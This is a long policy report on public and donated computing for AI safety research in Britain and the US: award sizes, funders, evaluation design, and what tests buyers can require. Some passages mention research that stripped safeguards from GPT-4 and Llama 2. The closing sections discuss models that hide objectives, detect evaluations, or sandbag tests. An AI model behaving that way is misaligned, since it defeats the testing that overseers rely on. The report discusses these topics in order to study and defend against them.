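The largest Innovator award, 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, is equivalent to running 34 processors continuously for that period and uses 0.3% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. A full award from the open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, uses 2.9%. The whole machine could supply about 4,800 Gateway awards a year but only 34 full open access awards, and in practice fewer of either, because some processors are always idle or under repair. Small awards evidently take up little capacity, and the hard choices are about the large ones.

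### What safety experiments need

The cost of a safety experiment depends mostly on whether the researcher runs an existing model, retrains it or builds a new one. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of text:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token of text, compared with six for training. A processor of the kind in Isambard-AI might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Models write text less efficiently than they read it, so the first estimate below assumes a quarter of that speed.

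| Experiment | Approximate GPU-hours | Smallest AIRR award that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: a 70-billion-parameter model writes 2 billion tokens of answers to test questions | 800 | Gateway |
| Safety training: retrain that model 200 times, on 100 million tokens each time, to see whether a safeguard survives | 5,800 | Gateway |
| Interpretability: train a tool that picks out concepts in each of the model's 80 layers | 6,100 | Gateway |
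| The same interpretability work with ten different settings | 61,000 | Innovator or open access call |
| Train ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, on a trillion tokens each, with different amounts of dangerous material removed | 290,000 | Open access call |
| Train one model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations | 6.9 million | None |

The interpretability estimate assumes that each layer's tool has 2 billion parameters and is trained on 8 billion tokens. All these figures are rough and probably too low, because real projects also use computing time on failed runs and on finding settings that work. A group would be wise to ask for two or three times the calculated amount.

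On these numbers, Gateway looks more useful than its size suggests. It would cover a serious study of whether safeguards on a mid-sized open model hold up, and that sort of work could become a test for buyers. But the computing time needed rises in proportion to the size of the model. With 700 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the 200 retraining runs would take 58,000 GPU-hours, which is more than any route now open to a university would cover.

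Public computing makes the most difference for training models from scratch, but this is also the work for which it runs out first. To test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, a researcher has to train at least one model with the material and one without. Few academics could do this at a useful size on four GPUs. On Isambard-AI they could do it with models of 7 billion parameters, though the results might not hold for frontier models. A single training run at the EU's threshold would take five times the largest award in AIRR's open access call.

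Public machines are also falling behind company ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company systems had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows by about 40% a year. Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Isambard-AI has between 0.2% and 0.5% as many processors, which are of the same generation as the H100.

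The British government has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. That is growth of about 80% a year, close to the past rate for public machines and well below the rate for companies' machines. Keeping up with the companies would matter if the aim were to build frontier models, but safety researchers can often learn what they need from a smaller model, or from one a company has already trained, if the company gives them access.

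### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026 BIST published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of AIRR's set-up and early operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". The vast majority of users it surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

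These are good results for a new programme, but a survey of users leaves out people who applied unsuccessfully or never applied. It also relies on researchers' opinions of a service they got free and would like to keep. As with Cyber Essentials, comparing lottery winners with losers would be a better test. UKRI already draws lots for some awards, so it has most of what such a study needs, provided it keeps track of the losers. BIST has taken a step towards this. According to the *Cloud access call*, it expects unsuccessful applicants to its pilot of commercial cloud time to take part in the evaluation too.

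The evaluation was supposed to cover safety. DSIT's *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025), the notice of the £265,224 contract with London Economics, lists the programme's objectives as greater scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, increased AI adoption "and safer AI". The findings that Salmon reports cover innovation, skills and partnerships, but not whether AI became safer or how many projects aimed to make it safer.

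It is too early to expect proof that the programme has made AI safer, since a developer may take years to adopt a published safeguard. But the government could already count the projects that study safety, the GPU-hours they used and the tests or methods they released. Without those numbers, a later evaluation will have no baseline.

AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period London Economics studied. By the end of that period there were signs that this was changing, mainly because the government had begun offering time to start-ups through Sovereign AI, its venture fund. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells computing power, reports that start-ups sent Sovereign AI more than 200 applications in three months, asking for over 67 million GPU-hours in all. Isambard-AI would need 1.4 years to supply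 that if it did nothing else. The time is free, so applicants probably asked for more than they need. Still, Sovereign AI could take up a large part of the machine, and UKRI decides how many new Gateway awards to make partly by how busy the machines are.

### An implausible estimate of national demand

BIST published a second study alongside the evaluation, in which the consultancy Technopolis estimated how much AI computing Britain needs. Salmon reports the estimate as 33 to 40 billion H100-equivalent GPU-hours a year now, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

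The present-day figure is almost certainly wrong, or measures something other than chips in use. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, 33 billion is equivalent to 3.8 million H100s running nonstop, and 40 billion to 4.6 million. Both are well above Epoch AI's highest estimate for DeepMind. An H100 at full load draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so 3.8 million of them would need 2.6 gigawatts for the chips alone. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* puts the total capacity of all Britain's data centres, most of which do no AI work, at 1.59 gigawatts.

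British users can rent chips abroad, so the power figures don't settle the matter, but another figure from the same study does. Salmon reports that national facilities meet around 15% of current demand. If demand were 33 billion GPU-hours, that share would be about 5 billion, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public machine, could supply in a year.

Assuming that "billion" was a misprint for "million" doesn't help either. Total British demand would then be 33 to 40 million GPU-hours, less than Isambard-AI alone can provide. The national facilities' 15% would be 5 or 6 million, less than UKRI offered in a single call. Neither version is a sound basis for planning a supercomputer until Technopolis or BIST explains how the estimate was built.

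The study's findings about where people get their computing are more believable. Almost half of the users surveyed had access to local or private machines, and academics did just under a third of their computing on national ones. The national share is probably too high, because, as Technopolis acknowledges, its way of inviting responses favoured people who already use national facilities. Technopolis also found that mentions of AI in arts and humanities research had more than tripled in five years. That growth was from a small base, but it means safety researchers will be competing for time with people from almost every discipline.

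### The American programme

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) owns much less than AIRR does, and mainly matches researchers with computers, data and models that other organisations contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 and runs it. NSF counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 organisations outside government as partners. By September 2026, according to MeriTalk, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, an average of about 25 a month.

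Relying on contributions let the NSF start without first building a supercomputer, and it gives researchers a choice of hardware. It also makes the supply hard to predict. An agency that lends time on its machines may need them back for its own work, and a company can decide it would earn more by renting its chips to customers. A professor who wants to hire a doctoral student for a four-year project on frontier risks needs to know that computing time will still be available in the third year.

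The NSF is trying to make the arrangement more permanent. In September 2026 it announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the contributors, run the website where researchers find resources, train users and move the useful parts of the pilot into a lasting service. Better coordination should cut the time researchers waste on unfamiliar systems, but it does not oblige anyone to contribute.

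NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would formally establish it. A law would make NAIRR harder for a future administration to drop, but Congress would still have to approve its funding each year. Unlike NAIRR, AIRR doesn't depend on borrowed machines, because the UK government has paid for its own, but ministers can change its priorities at any time.

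### How much goes to safety research

Neither programme's headline figures show how much computing time goes to safety. NAIRR's founding report, the Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), named AI auditing, testing and evaluation, trustworthy AI and AI safety among the critical areas that shared computing could open up, but naming these fields does not reserve any computing time for them. More specifically, Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan (2024), in *National AI Research Infrastructure Needs to Support Independent Evaluation of Performance Claims*, asked for a research infrastructure designed to let independent researchers check whether AI products work as their sellers claim. That would have been close to what public buyers now lack.

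Britain's rules allow safety projects but don't favour them. UKRI's examples of suitable Gateway topics include algorithms that resist attack, explain their decisions clearly or detect bias. Applicants must also show how their work supports government policy, which shouldn't be difficult for someone studying AI-assisted cyberattacks. It may be harder for someone studying whether a model can hide its abilities from testers, because the benefit is less immediate and isn't specific to any industry.

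The open access call was less promising for safety research. Its priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A safety researcher could have applied under the heading of new algorithms and software tools, but "alignment to the call's priority area(s)" was one of the criteria, and other applicants scored the proposals. A materials scientist might well prefer a project on better batteries to one on detecting deceptive models. Applicants were also asked about ethical and responsible research, but that concerns how a team conducts its project, not whether the project is about safety.

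If safety projects won 3% of the call's 8 million GPU-hours, they would share 240,000, which is less than the ten-model experiment in the table would need. If they won 10%, they would have 800,000, enough for that experiment and eight of the larger interpretability projects. Whether British academics can do this kind of work on public machines therefore depends on a few percentage points of the allocation.

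Safety research could receive a low share of computing time even if the process is fair. Few academics work on frontier risks, and some of them need little hardware because they test models over the internet. Others may not apply because they have no engineer or can get time through a programme reserved for safety research, such as AISI's Alignment Project. Giving more hours to a field with few applicants would leave processors idle.

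UKRI could show which of these explanations is right by publishing the number of safety applications, the number that succeeded and the hours they received. If safety researchers apply often and are rejected, the priorities or the reviewers are the likely cause. If they rarely apply, money for staff would do more good than a reserved quota of GPU-hours. Two people could read the summaries of the 414 university projects and sort them by hand in perhaps a week. This would be more reliable than asking applicants to label their own projects, because some would stretch "safety" to cover any algorithm that makes fewer mistakes.

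## Computing resources reserved for safety research

A safety researcher who applies for time on AIRR competes with people designing batteries and fusion reactors. Some governments, companies and charities avoid this by reserving money or machines for AI safety. The organisers of each scheme decide what counts as safety, and their definitions vary widely. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends computers to researchers. Its *Compute Cluster* web page lists papers on detecting Android malware and finding flaws in ordinary software among the work the center has supported. AISI's Alignment Project would probably have turned both down, because it funds work on AI systems that might act against people's intentions.

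Reserved schemes also differ from AIRR in how they select applicants and what they award. Applicants to AIRR's Gateway route go through one quick review and receive computing time but no money. The Alignment Project used expert panels, and its grants could pay for staff as well as processors.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that do not try. Research on criminals who misuse a model that follows their instructions mostly falls outside both challenges, although misuse is also a frontier risk.

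AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service, and private venture capital for start-ups. The smallest grants were £50,000. Researchers in any country could apply, whereas AIRR requires a contract with a UK organisation.

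The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes two stages of selection. The institute first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. It then gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who spent a few weeks helping to improve the full proposal. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, so they could not vote for projects they had helped to write.

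The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. This means 59% of shortlisted applicants received a grant, but the first stage had already eliminated about seven in eight applicants. AISI's timetable allowed a week for that stage, which is long enough to remove weak and irrelevant proposals but probably too short to rank the good ones reliably.

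By February 2026 new donors had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the projects came from eight countries. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. This work may need little computing. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the funding programme's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

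Alignment Project grants can pay for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, but not for equipment that will be used mostly after the project ends, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Winners normally receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on their progress. A university can easily wait for payment, but a five-person non-profit that spends £40,000 a month would need savings or a loan. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it was funding them directly. Recruiting a postdoctoral researcher can take much of a six-month project, so AISI let applicants include hiring time in their plans.

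The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals for later rounds, and in February the government promised a second round that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. The change came soon after AISI's chief scientist and other members of the project's team had announced that they were starting a new organisation, Resolution. Their departure may have contributed, and in any case a programme that depends on a few specialists is hard to keep going when they leave.

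### Nvidia's pledge to Britain

In October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading messages and operating software. CNA points out that Britain has no major AI developer of its own but wants a leading role in evaluating AI and managing its risks.

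Nvidia will pay $50 million a year for time on machines in Britain owned by its "cloud partners", companies that rent out its chips. Most of the money will go to the wider safety and security research community. The rest will support two new university laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London), and robotics safety at Imperial College London.

The announcement did not explain how other researchers would apply, who would choose among them or how the organisers would define agent safety. It also did not give the number of GPU-hours or the price per hour. Nvidia still had to choose the cloud companies and settle the technical design and commercial terms.

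The missing price greatly affects how much computing time the money would buy. At $2.70 an hour (about £2), $50 million would buy 18.5 million GPU-hours a year, nearly 40% of what Isambard-AI could supply. At $5 an hour it would buy 10 million, still more than the 8 million GPU-hours in AIRR's whole open access call, which did not list safety among its priorities. If researchers can get access to this time, a shortage of people may soon limit British safety research more than a shortage of processors.

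### A charity's cluster and a very large grant

The Center for AI Safety has let safety researchers use its computing cluster for several years. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 256 Nvidia A100 processors in 32 machines. Running nonstop, the processors would supply 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, though the A100 is a generation older than the processors in Isambard-AI. A support team helps users run their experiments.

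The users include professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and Tübingen, and the centre lists about 50 papers that used the cluster. One describes an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another describes a lie detector that puts a fixed set of unrelated questions to a model after a suspected lie and uses the answers to predict whether the model lied.

New users have found it hard to get access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. In spring 2025 the centre turned away all applicants, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. By September it was accepting new outside users only if they already held an AI safety grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences. Existing users have to report on their work after the deadlines of the main machine learning conferences. The *New Project Approval Form* states that extensions depend partly on what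 a team has already produced on the cluster. This keeps processors from sitting idle, but it favours teams that publish quickly over those doing slower research.

Private funding can be much larger. Resolution is a non-profit that combines part of AISI's alignment team with Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of core funding from the philanthropic funder and $52 million more that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the total is about £119 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 projects. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving calls it the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the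 first conversation.

Charities also give individual academics money for computing. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of about $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. The table below uses an assumed price of £2 or $2.70 per GPU-hour for everything except the cluster, so its figures are only a guide to scale.

| Source | Amount | Approximate GPU-hours |
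|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's pledge | $50 million a year | 18.5 million a year |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 256 older processors | 2.2 million a year |
| Amazon credits for the Alignment Project at launch | Up to £5 million in total | 2.5 million in total |
| Grant to Steinhardt's laboratory | $2.6 million over three years | 320,000 a year |

If the Alignment Project's 60 winners shared the Amazon credits equally, each would get about 42,000 GPU-hours. That is more than AIRR's Gateway awards, which go up to 10,000 (or 15,000 with a one-off extension), but less than its larger calls, which start at 50,000. Projects in economics or mathematics would probably use less than their share, leaving more for the others.

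### Why researchers need more than processors

The 10,000 GPU-hours in a Gateway award are worth about £20,000. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university £90,000 a year, three months of that person's time costs £22,500. A university that has to hire someone to use the award can therefore spend more on staff than the computing time is worth.

Experienced researchers are also scarce. Resolution announced plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it offers pay well above academic levels. Its founders concede that this may worsen the shortage elsewhere. They do not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so universities must train new researchers while losing some of the people who could teach them.

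A team with plenty of processors and staff may still be unable to get access to the model it wants to study. The most capable models belong to companies, which rarely let outsiders inspect the weights. Resolution's founders expect developers to withhold some of their strongest models from the public for long periods and share them only with organisations that have good security. A university department that lets visitors bring their own laptops may struggle to qualify.

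Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, anticipated much of this when they advised the planners of NAIRR. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), they predicted that companies would increasingly offer their models through an API, which lets people use a model on the developer's computers without downloading it. They proposed that NAIRR let researchers spend their computing budgets on such models, including those that private companies host.

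Their main argument was that studying a model costs far less than building one. They estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of roughly 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens in all. At $0.06 per thousand tokens, the experiment would have cost $24. Training PaLM, a Google model of the time, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. An API also spares academics the engineering work of getting a huge model to run.

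Under the proposal, NAIRR would build a platform where researchers could query, compare and retrain models and study their internal workings. Researchers could easily access most models but would have to apply to use the ones most open to misuse. NAIRR could restrict what they asked or changed, and monitor for suspicious activity. Heim and Anderljung also wanted stricter reviews for projects that received more computing power, because a publicly funded model could itself be dangerous.

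They expected private companies to be the hardest to persuade. Some might join to earn public trust or to have outsiders find faults, and NAIRR could pay others and protect their trade secrets with strong security. These incentives were probably more persuasive in 2022 than now. As the procurement figures showed, even a $200 million government contract is a tiny share of a leading developer's revenue, so a research fee would matter little. A condition in a large federal purchase might work better, although it would face the same problem of bargaining power.

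### How a shared model service works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service funded by the National Science Foundation, already provides part of what Heim and Anderljung wanted. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama among the models that researchers can examine remotely. Registration is free.

In the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using a free tool called NNsight. The tool turns the experiment into a list of operations, such as recording the signals in one layer of the model or altering them to see how the answer changes. It then sends the list to a server that is already running the model, and the server returns the results. A commercial chatbot service would show the researcher only the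 final answer.

Many people can use the same copy of the model, which saves hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors to hold it. If 20 groups each ran their own copy, they would need at least 220 processors, many of which would sit idle while people read results or wrote code.

NDIF needs a large computer, and NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes plans to run it on DeltaAI, a public machine in Illinois. Some other public computing centres run simpler services. In October, Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* (2026) listed four open models that American researchers could use through a chat page or an API. In May, Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reported that Argonne National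 Laboratory was setting up a similar service for scientists at the national laboratories.

NDIF's examples are all models that anyone may download, so it provides the hardware to study large models but not permission to study private ones. Its design could be useful for giving researchers access to private models, because they send in experiments and never need a copy of the weights. But a clever experiment might still extract trade secrets, so the developer would probably insist on checking both the experiments and their results.

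A large open model is good enough for many safety questions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine learning literature and found a growing gap in research on the internals of large models, which suggests that much work remains to be done with the models already available. But a researcher who wants to know whether a particular company's newest model hides its abilities has to study that model.

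### When donors sell chips and models

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. Companies that pay for safety research might steer it towards questions that suit them, or away from results that would embarrass them or slow their sales.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection and only let AISI fund more proposals that experts had already vetted. The timing supports this, because reviewers had already assessed a large pool of proposals by the time of the grant. At an average of £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later donations allowed AISI to fund roughly 27 more.

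But AISI's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and limits on publication can depend on who provides the money. A company that joined before the next selection could therefore have more influence than OpenAI had in the first one. AISI could prevent this by pooling corporate donations, keeping donors off the selection panels and guaranteeing every successful applicant the right to publish.

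An arrangement that keeps donors at a distance can also change later. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created a safety research fund of more than $10 million, which an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered at first. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The association now manages money for research into its members' products, though this does not show that the grants got worse.

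Donors can also shape a field without interfering in individual decisions. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore theory and unusual ideas. This fairly describes the resources each group has, but outsiders find it difficult to study frontier models partly because companies like OpenAI control access to them. If independent researchers stick to theory, nobody outside the companies except a few government testers will check the companies' claims about their own systems.

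Nvidia's interests are different, since it benefits when more people use its chips, whoever makes the models. Its announcement mentions research that uses two Nvidia products, the OpenShell software and the Sentry reference design. Safeguards for these products could protect many users, but researchers might neglect equally serious risks in systems that don't use them. Nvidia is also unlikely to welcome a study that recommends limits on the sale of advanced chips. If Nvidia agrees, Britain could reduce the risk that the company's interests shape the research by having UKRI or AISI allocate the computing time by published criteria.

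Refusing corporate money would leave the field with much less to spend, though perhaps not for long. Resolution started with a single philanthropic funder, and its founders chose independence partly so they could speak out if alignment proved very difficult. A field with several large funders of different kinds should be harder for any one of them to steer.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

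Some research improves a model's abilities as well as its safety. One Alignment Project grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a method for training AI models more predictably. If developers could predict what a model would learn, they might be able to steer it away from dangerous behaviour. The researchers will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

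A faster method would be valuable to any developer. If it cut training costs by 10%, a company that spent $1 billion on training would save $100 million, or could train a larger model for the same price. That saving would be nearly three times the Alignment Project's total funding, but the method would improve safety only if the company also used the part that steers behaviour.

Safety research that also speeds up AI development may still be worth funding. Leading developers already employ many people to speed up training, so an academic team is likely to add little to their pace, whereas far fewer people work on making the results of training predictable. Companies also will not adopt safeguards that make their models much worse. Funders could compare how much a project adds to safety with how much it speeds up AI development, and ask applicants to estimate both.

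Nvidia's programme will especially need a way to decide what counts as safety research, because two of its named beneficiaries have broad aims. BOLD studies how AI systems can learn and adapt alongside people, and SOFAIR explores new designs for open-source AI. Nvidia promises that researchers will use the donated computing time only for agent safety and security, but an experiment on how an agent learns could contribute to a paper on either safety or performance. Someone outside the research team should decide whether a project qualifies before the work begins.

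Attackers can also learn from a published paper on how to defeat safeguards. Resolution plans to publish its work openly by default, after reviewing it for possible misuse. Researchers can also warn the affected developer and give it time to respond before releasing the details.

### Credits that expire

Cloud credits usually expire and work only with the company that issued them. A team that builds its experiments around Amazon's storage and job management will have to redo part of that work if it moves to AIRR or to one of Nvidia's partners. A team that can't make the move may start paying Amazon when the credits run out, which is one reason cloud companies are generous with credits.

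Most AI code runs on widely used free software, so researchers can move the core of an experiment fairly easily. The Alignment Project also had agreements with cloud providers other than Amazon. Renting also has an advantage over buying, because a laboratory that buys processors owns ageing hardware and has to pay for electricity and repairs.

It is harder to solve the problem that credits last only a short time. A doctoral project may take four years, while the Alignment Project's grants typically last two at most. Nvidia's five-year pledge would suit universities better if researchers could reserve time for several years at once. A cash grant for computing, like the one to Steinhardt's laboratory, lets the team change suppliers when prices or needs change. But companies often prefer to give credits because spare computing time costs them less than its listed price. Credits may therefore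 be the only support researchers can get.

### Finding out whether computing time makes a difference

The best evidence that donated computing supports useful research is the Center for AI Safety's list of papers that used its cluster. The papers report real results, and some attracted wide attention. But the list does not show what these researchers would have done without the cluster. The centre chose strong researchers, many of whom could have found other machines or studied questions that needed less computing.

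One of the listed papers illustrates the difficulty. It describes an experiment that reduced the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%, for a few hundred dollars. At $2.70 an hour, $300 buys about 110 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on four GPUs. The cluster may have been essential for earlier failed attempts, but a typical academic could have afforded the final experiment.

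The Alignment Project is too new to have produced much evidence. Grant winners must submit a final report, and AISI will check whether they achieved what they agreed to. This is a sensible way to oversee public money, but it cannot show how much difference the grant made.

A better evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who just missed one. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a later difference in their work is probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. AISI rejected 41 shortlisted applicants, which gives it a comparison group. However, it required proposals to pass all five criteria and let funders use their own scores, so it may not have a single ranking with a clear cutoff.

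There are also few projects to compare. Suppose projects just above the line produce an average of three useful results each and those just below produce two, with a standard deviation of two within each group. With ten projects on each side, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/10), or about 0.9, so an evaluator could not reliably distinguish the true gain of one result from chance. The evaluator would need about 63 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To reach that number, AISI would have to combine several rounds or share data with other funders. UKRI's lotteries for AIRR time could supply larger groups, but only if they included enough safety projects.

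To judge whether a computing grant succeeded, experts who do not know which applicants won could rate each team's best work. This would be a better measure than the number of papers, because a team can split one finding into three papers. The evaluator could also record whether any developer or testing body had adopted the work, and should record whether it made AI more capable. The evaluator should track rejected applicants for as long as the winners, because some will find money elsewhere, and a comparison that ignored this would make the grant look less useful than it was.

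Even a good comparison of this kind would measure the combined effect of cash, computing and expert advice. To isolate the effect of computing, a funder could give extra credits to a random half of its winners. It could also offer every winner a choice between £50,000 in credits and £50,000 in cash. If most took the cash to hire an engineer, the funder would learn within weeks that computing was not the field's greatest shortage.

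## Turning research into tests that buyers can require

A computing grant can help researchers invent a new way to test a model, but a public buyer needs a test that measures the risk it cares about and gives roughly the same result when a second team runs it. Until researchers produce such a test, a contract can demand only the evidence that suppliers already know how to provide, such as system cards and their own bias tests. In turn, a good method may never be used outside research if no customer asks for it.

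The distance between what governments want to know and what anyone can test is greatest for frontier models.

### What a model's behaviour cannot settle

Most tests of AI models are behavioural, meaning the tester gives the model questions or tasks and grades what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and guidelines now rely on these tests for claims the tests cannot support, namely that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and that its ability to cause a catastrophe stays within some limit.

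Two hypothetical models illustrate the argument. One has no hidden objective, while the other has one but detects when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. Both leave the same test record, so a buyer can't tell from the record which model it has. More tests don't help if the second model detects those too.

A little probability shows how much a pass is worth. Let h be the chance, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective, and q the chance that a model with one would pass. If a model without one always passes, the chance that a model which has passed is hiding something is

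hq / (hq + 1 − h).

If h is 10% and q is 20%, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%, a useful reduction. If q is 100%, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. Nobody knows q for a frontier model.

Some evidence suggests q could be high. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities, so a low score would not prove that it lacks them.

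Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests of bias, robustness or the presence of an ability. If a model breaks into a test network, for example, that shows it has the ability to do so. They object to inferring that a property is absent because nobody observed it.

Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments seem to assume with the access that outside testers usually get, and called the difference the "audit gap". Of the seven cases they discuss in most detail, they rated Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme best, because many of its claims can be checked by observing how a system behaves. They rated California's SB-53 worst. It kept an earlier, vetoed bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped the requirement for a third party to judge safety. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments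 against the primary legal text.

### What evidence from inside the model could add

A model processes each request by computing many layers of internal signals, called activations, which researchers who have the model's weights can record and alter. If a developer claimed that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, Seth and Sankarapu would ask for three kinds of evidence in addition to the usual refusal rates.

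The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model should refuse a request. The second is activation patching, in which the researcher alters the activations in one part of the model to see whether the refusals stop. If they do, that part helps cause the refusals. The third compares the model before and after safety training to check that the mechanism appeared during that training. An independent body would set minimum results before anyone ran the checks.

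Seth and Sankarapu cite some impressive early results from probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses will include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of the deceptive responses and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. It would help reviewers choose which responses to examine more closely, but its flags would be a poor basis for automatically failing a model.

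In a blind exercise, some researchers gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither those tools nor access to the data. Because that team lacked both, the exercise can't show how much the tools contributed.

Internal evidence can mislead too. A probe may give the same result every time without detecting the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to produce signals that look reassuring. Seth and Sankarapu reply that fooling three methods is harder than fooling one. That is true, but a developer who knows all three in advance can try to fool them all. They also concede that only probes and smaller-scale patching on models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters are practical today. The before-and-after comparison is not yet practical, partly because developers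 may not want to share the model as it was before safety training. Nor is full patching on models of 405 billion parameters or more, which are closer to the ones that worry governments most.

The checks that are practical today would need little computing. The proposal caps each one at about a day on a single H100, or 24 GPU-hours, so one AIRR Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover more than 400 checks. Researchers mainly lack access to the models' weights. More computing time would not give them that access, but a large public buyer might be able to obtain it through a contract.

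### Why imperfect tests are still worth requiring

Buyers should still ask for behavioural tests. If ten of every 100 systems on offer have a serious fault and a test catches seven of the ten, the faulty share among those that pass falls from 10% to about 3%. Most faults in public systems are not concealed. Michigan's fraud detector, for example, would have failed a simple comparison with old cases, without the need for a probe.

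Defenders of behavioural testing also point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept evidence that falls short of proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Their answer seems right for hidden objectives, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing a benefits assistant.

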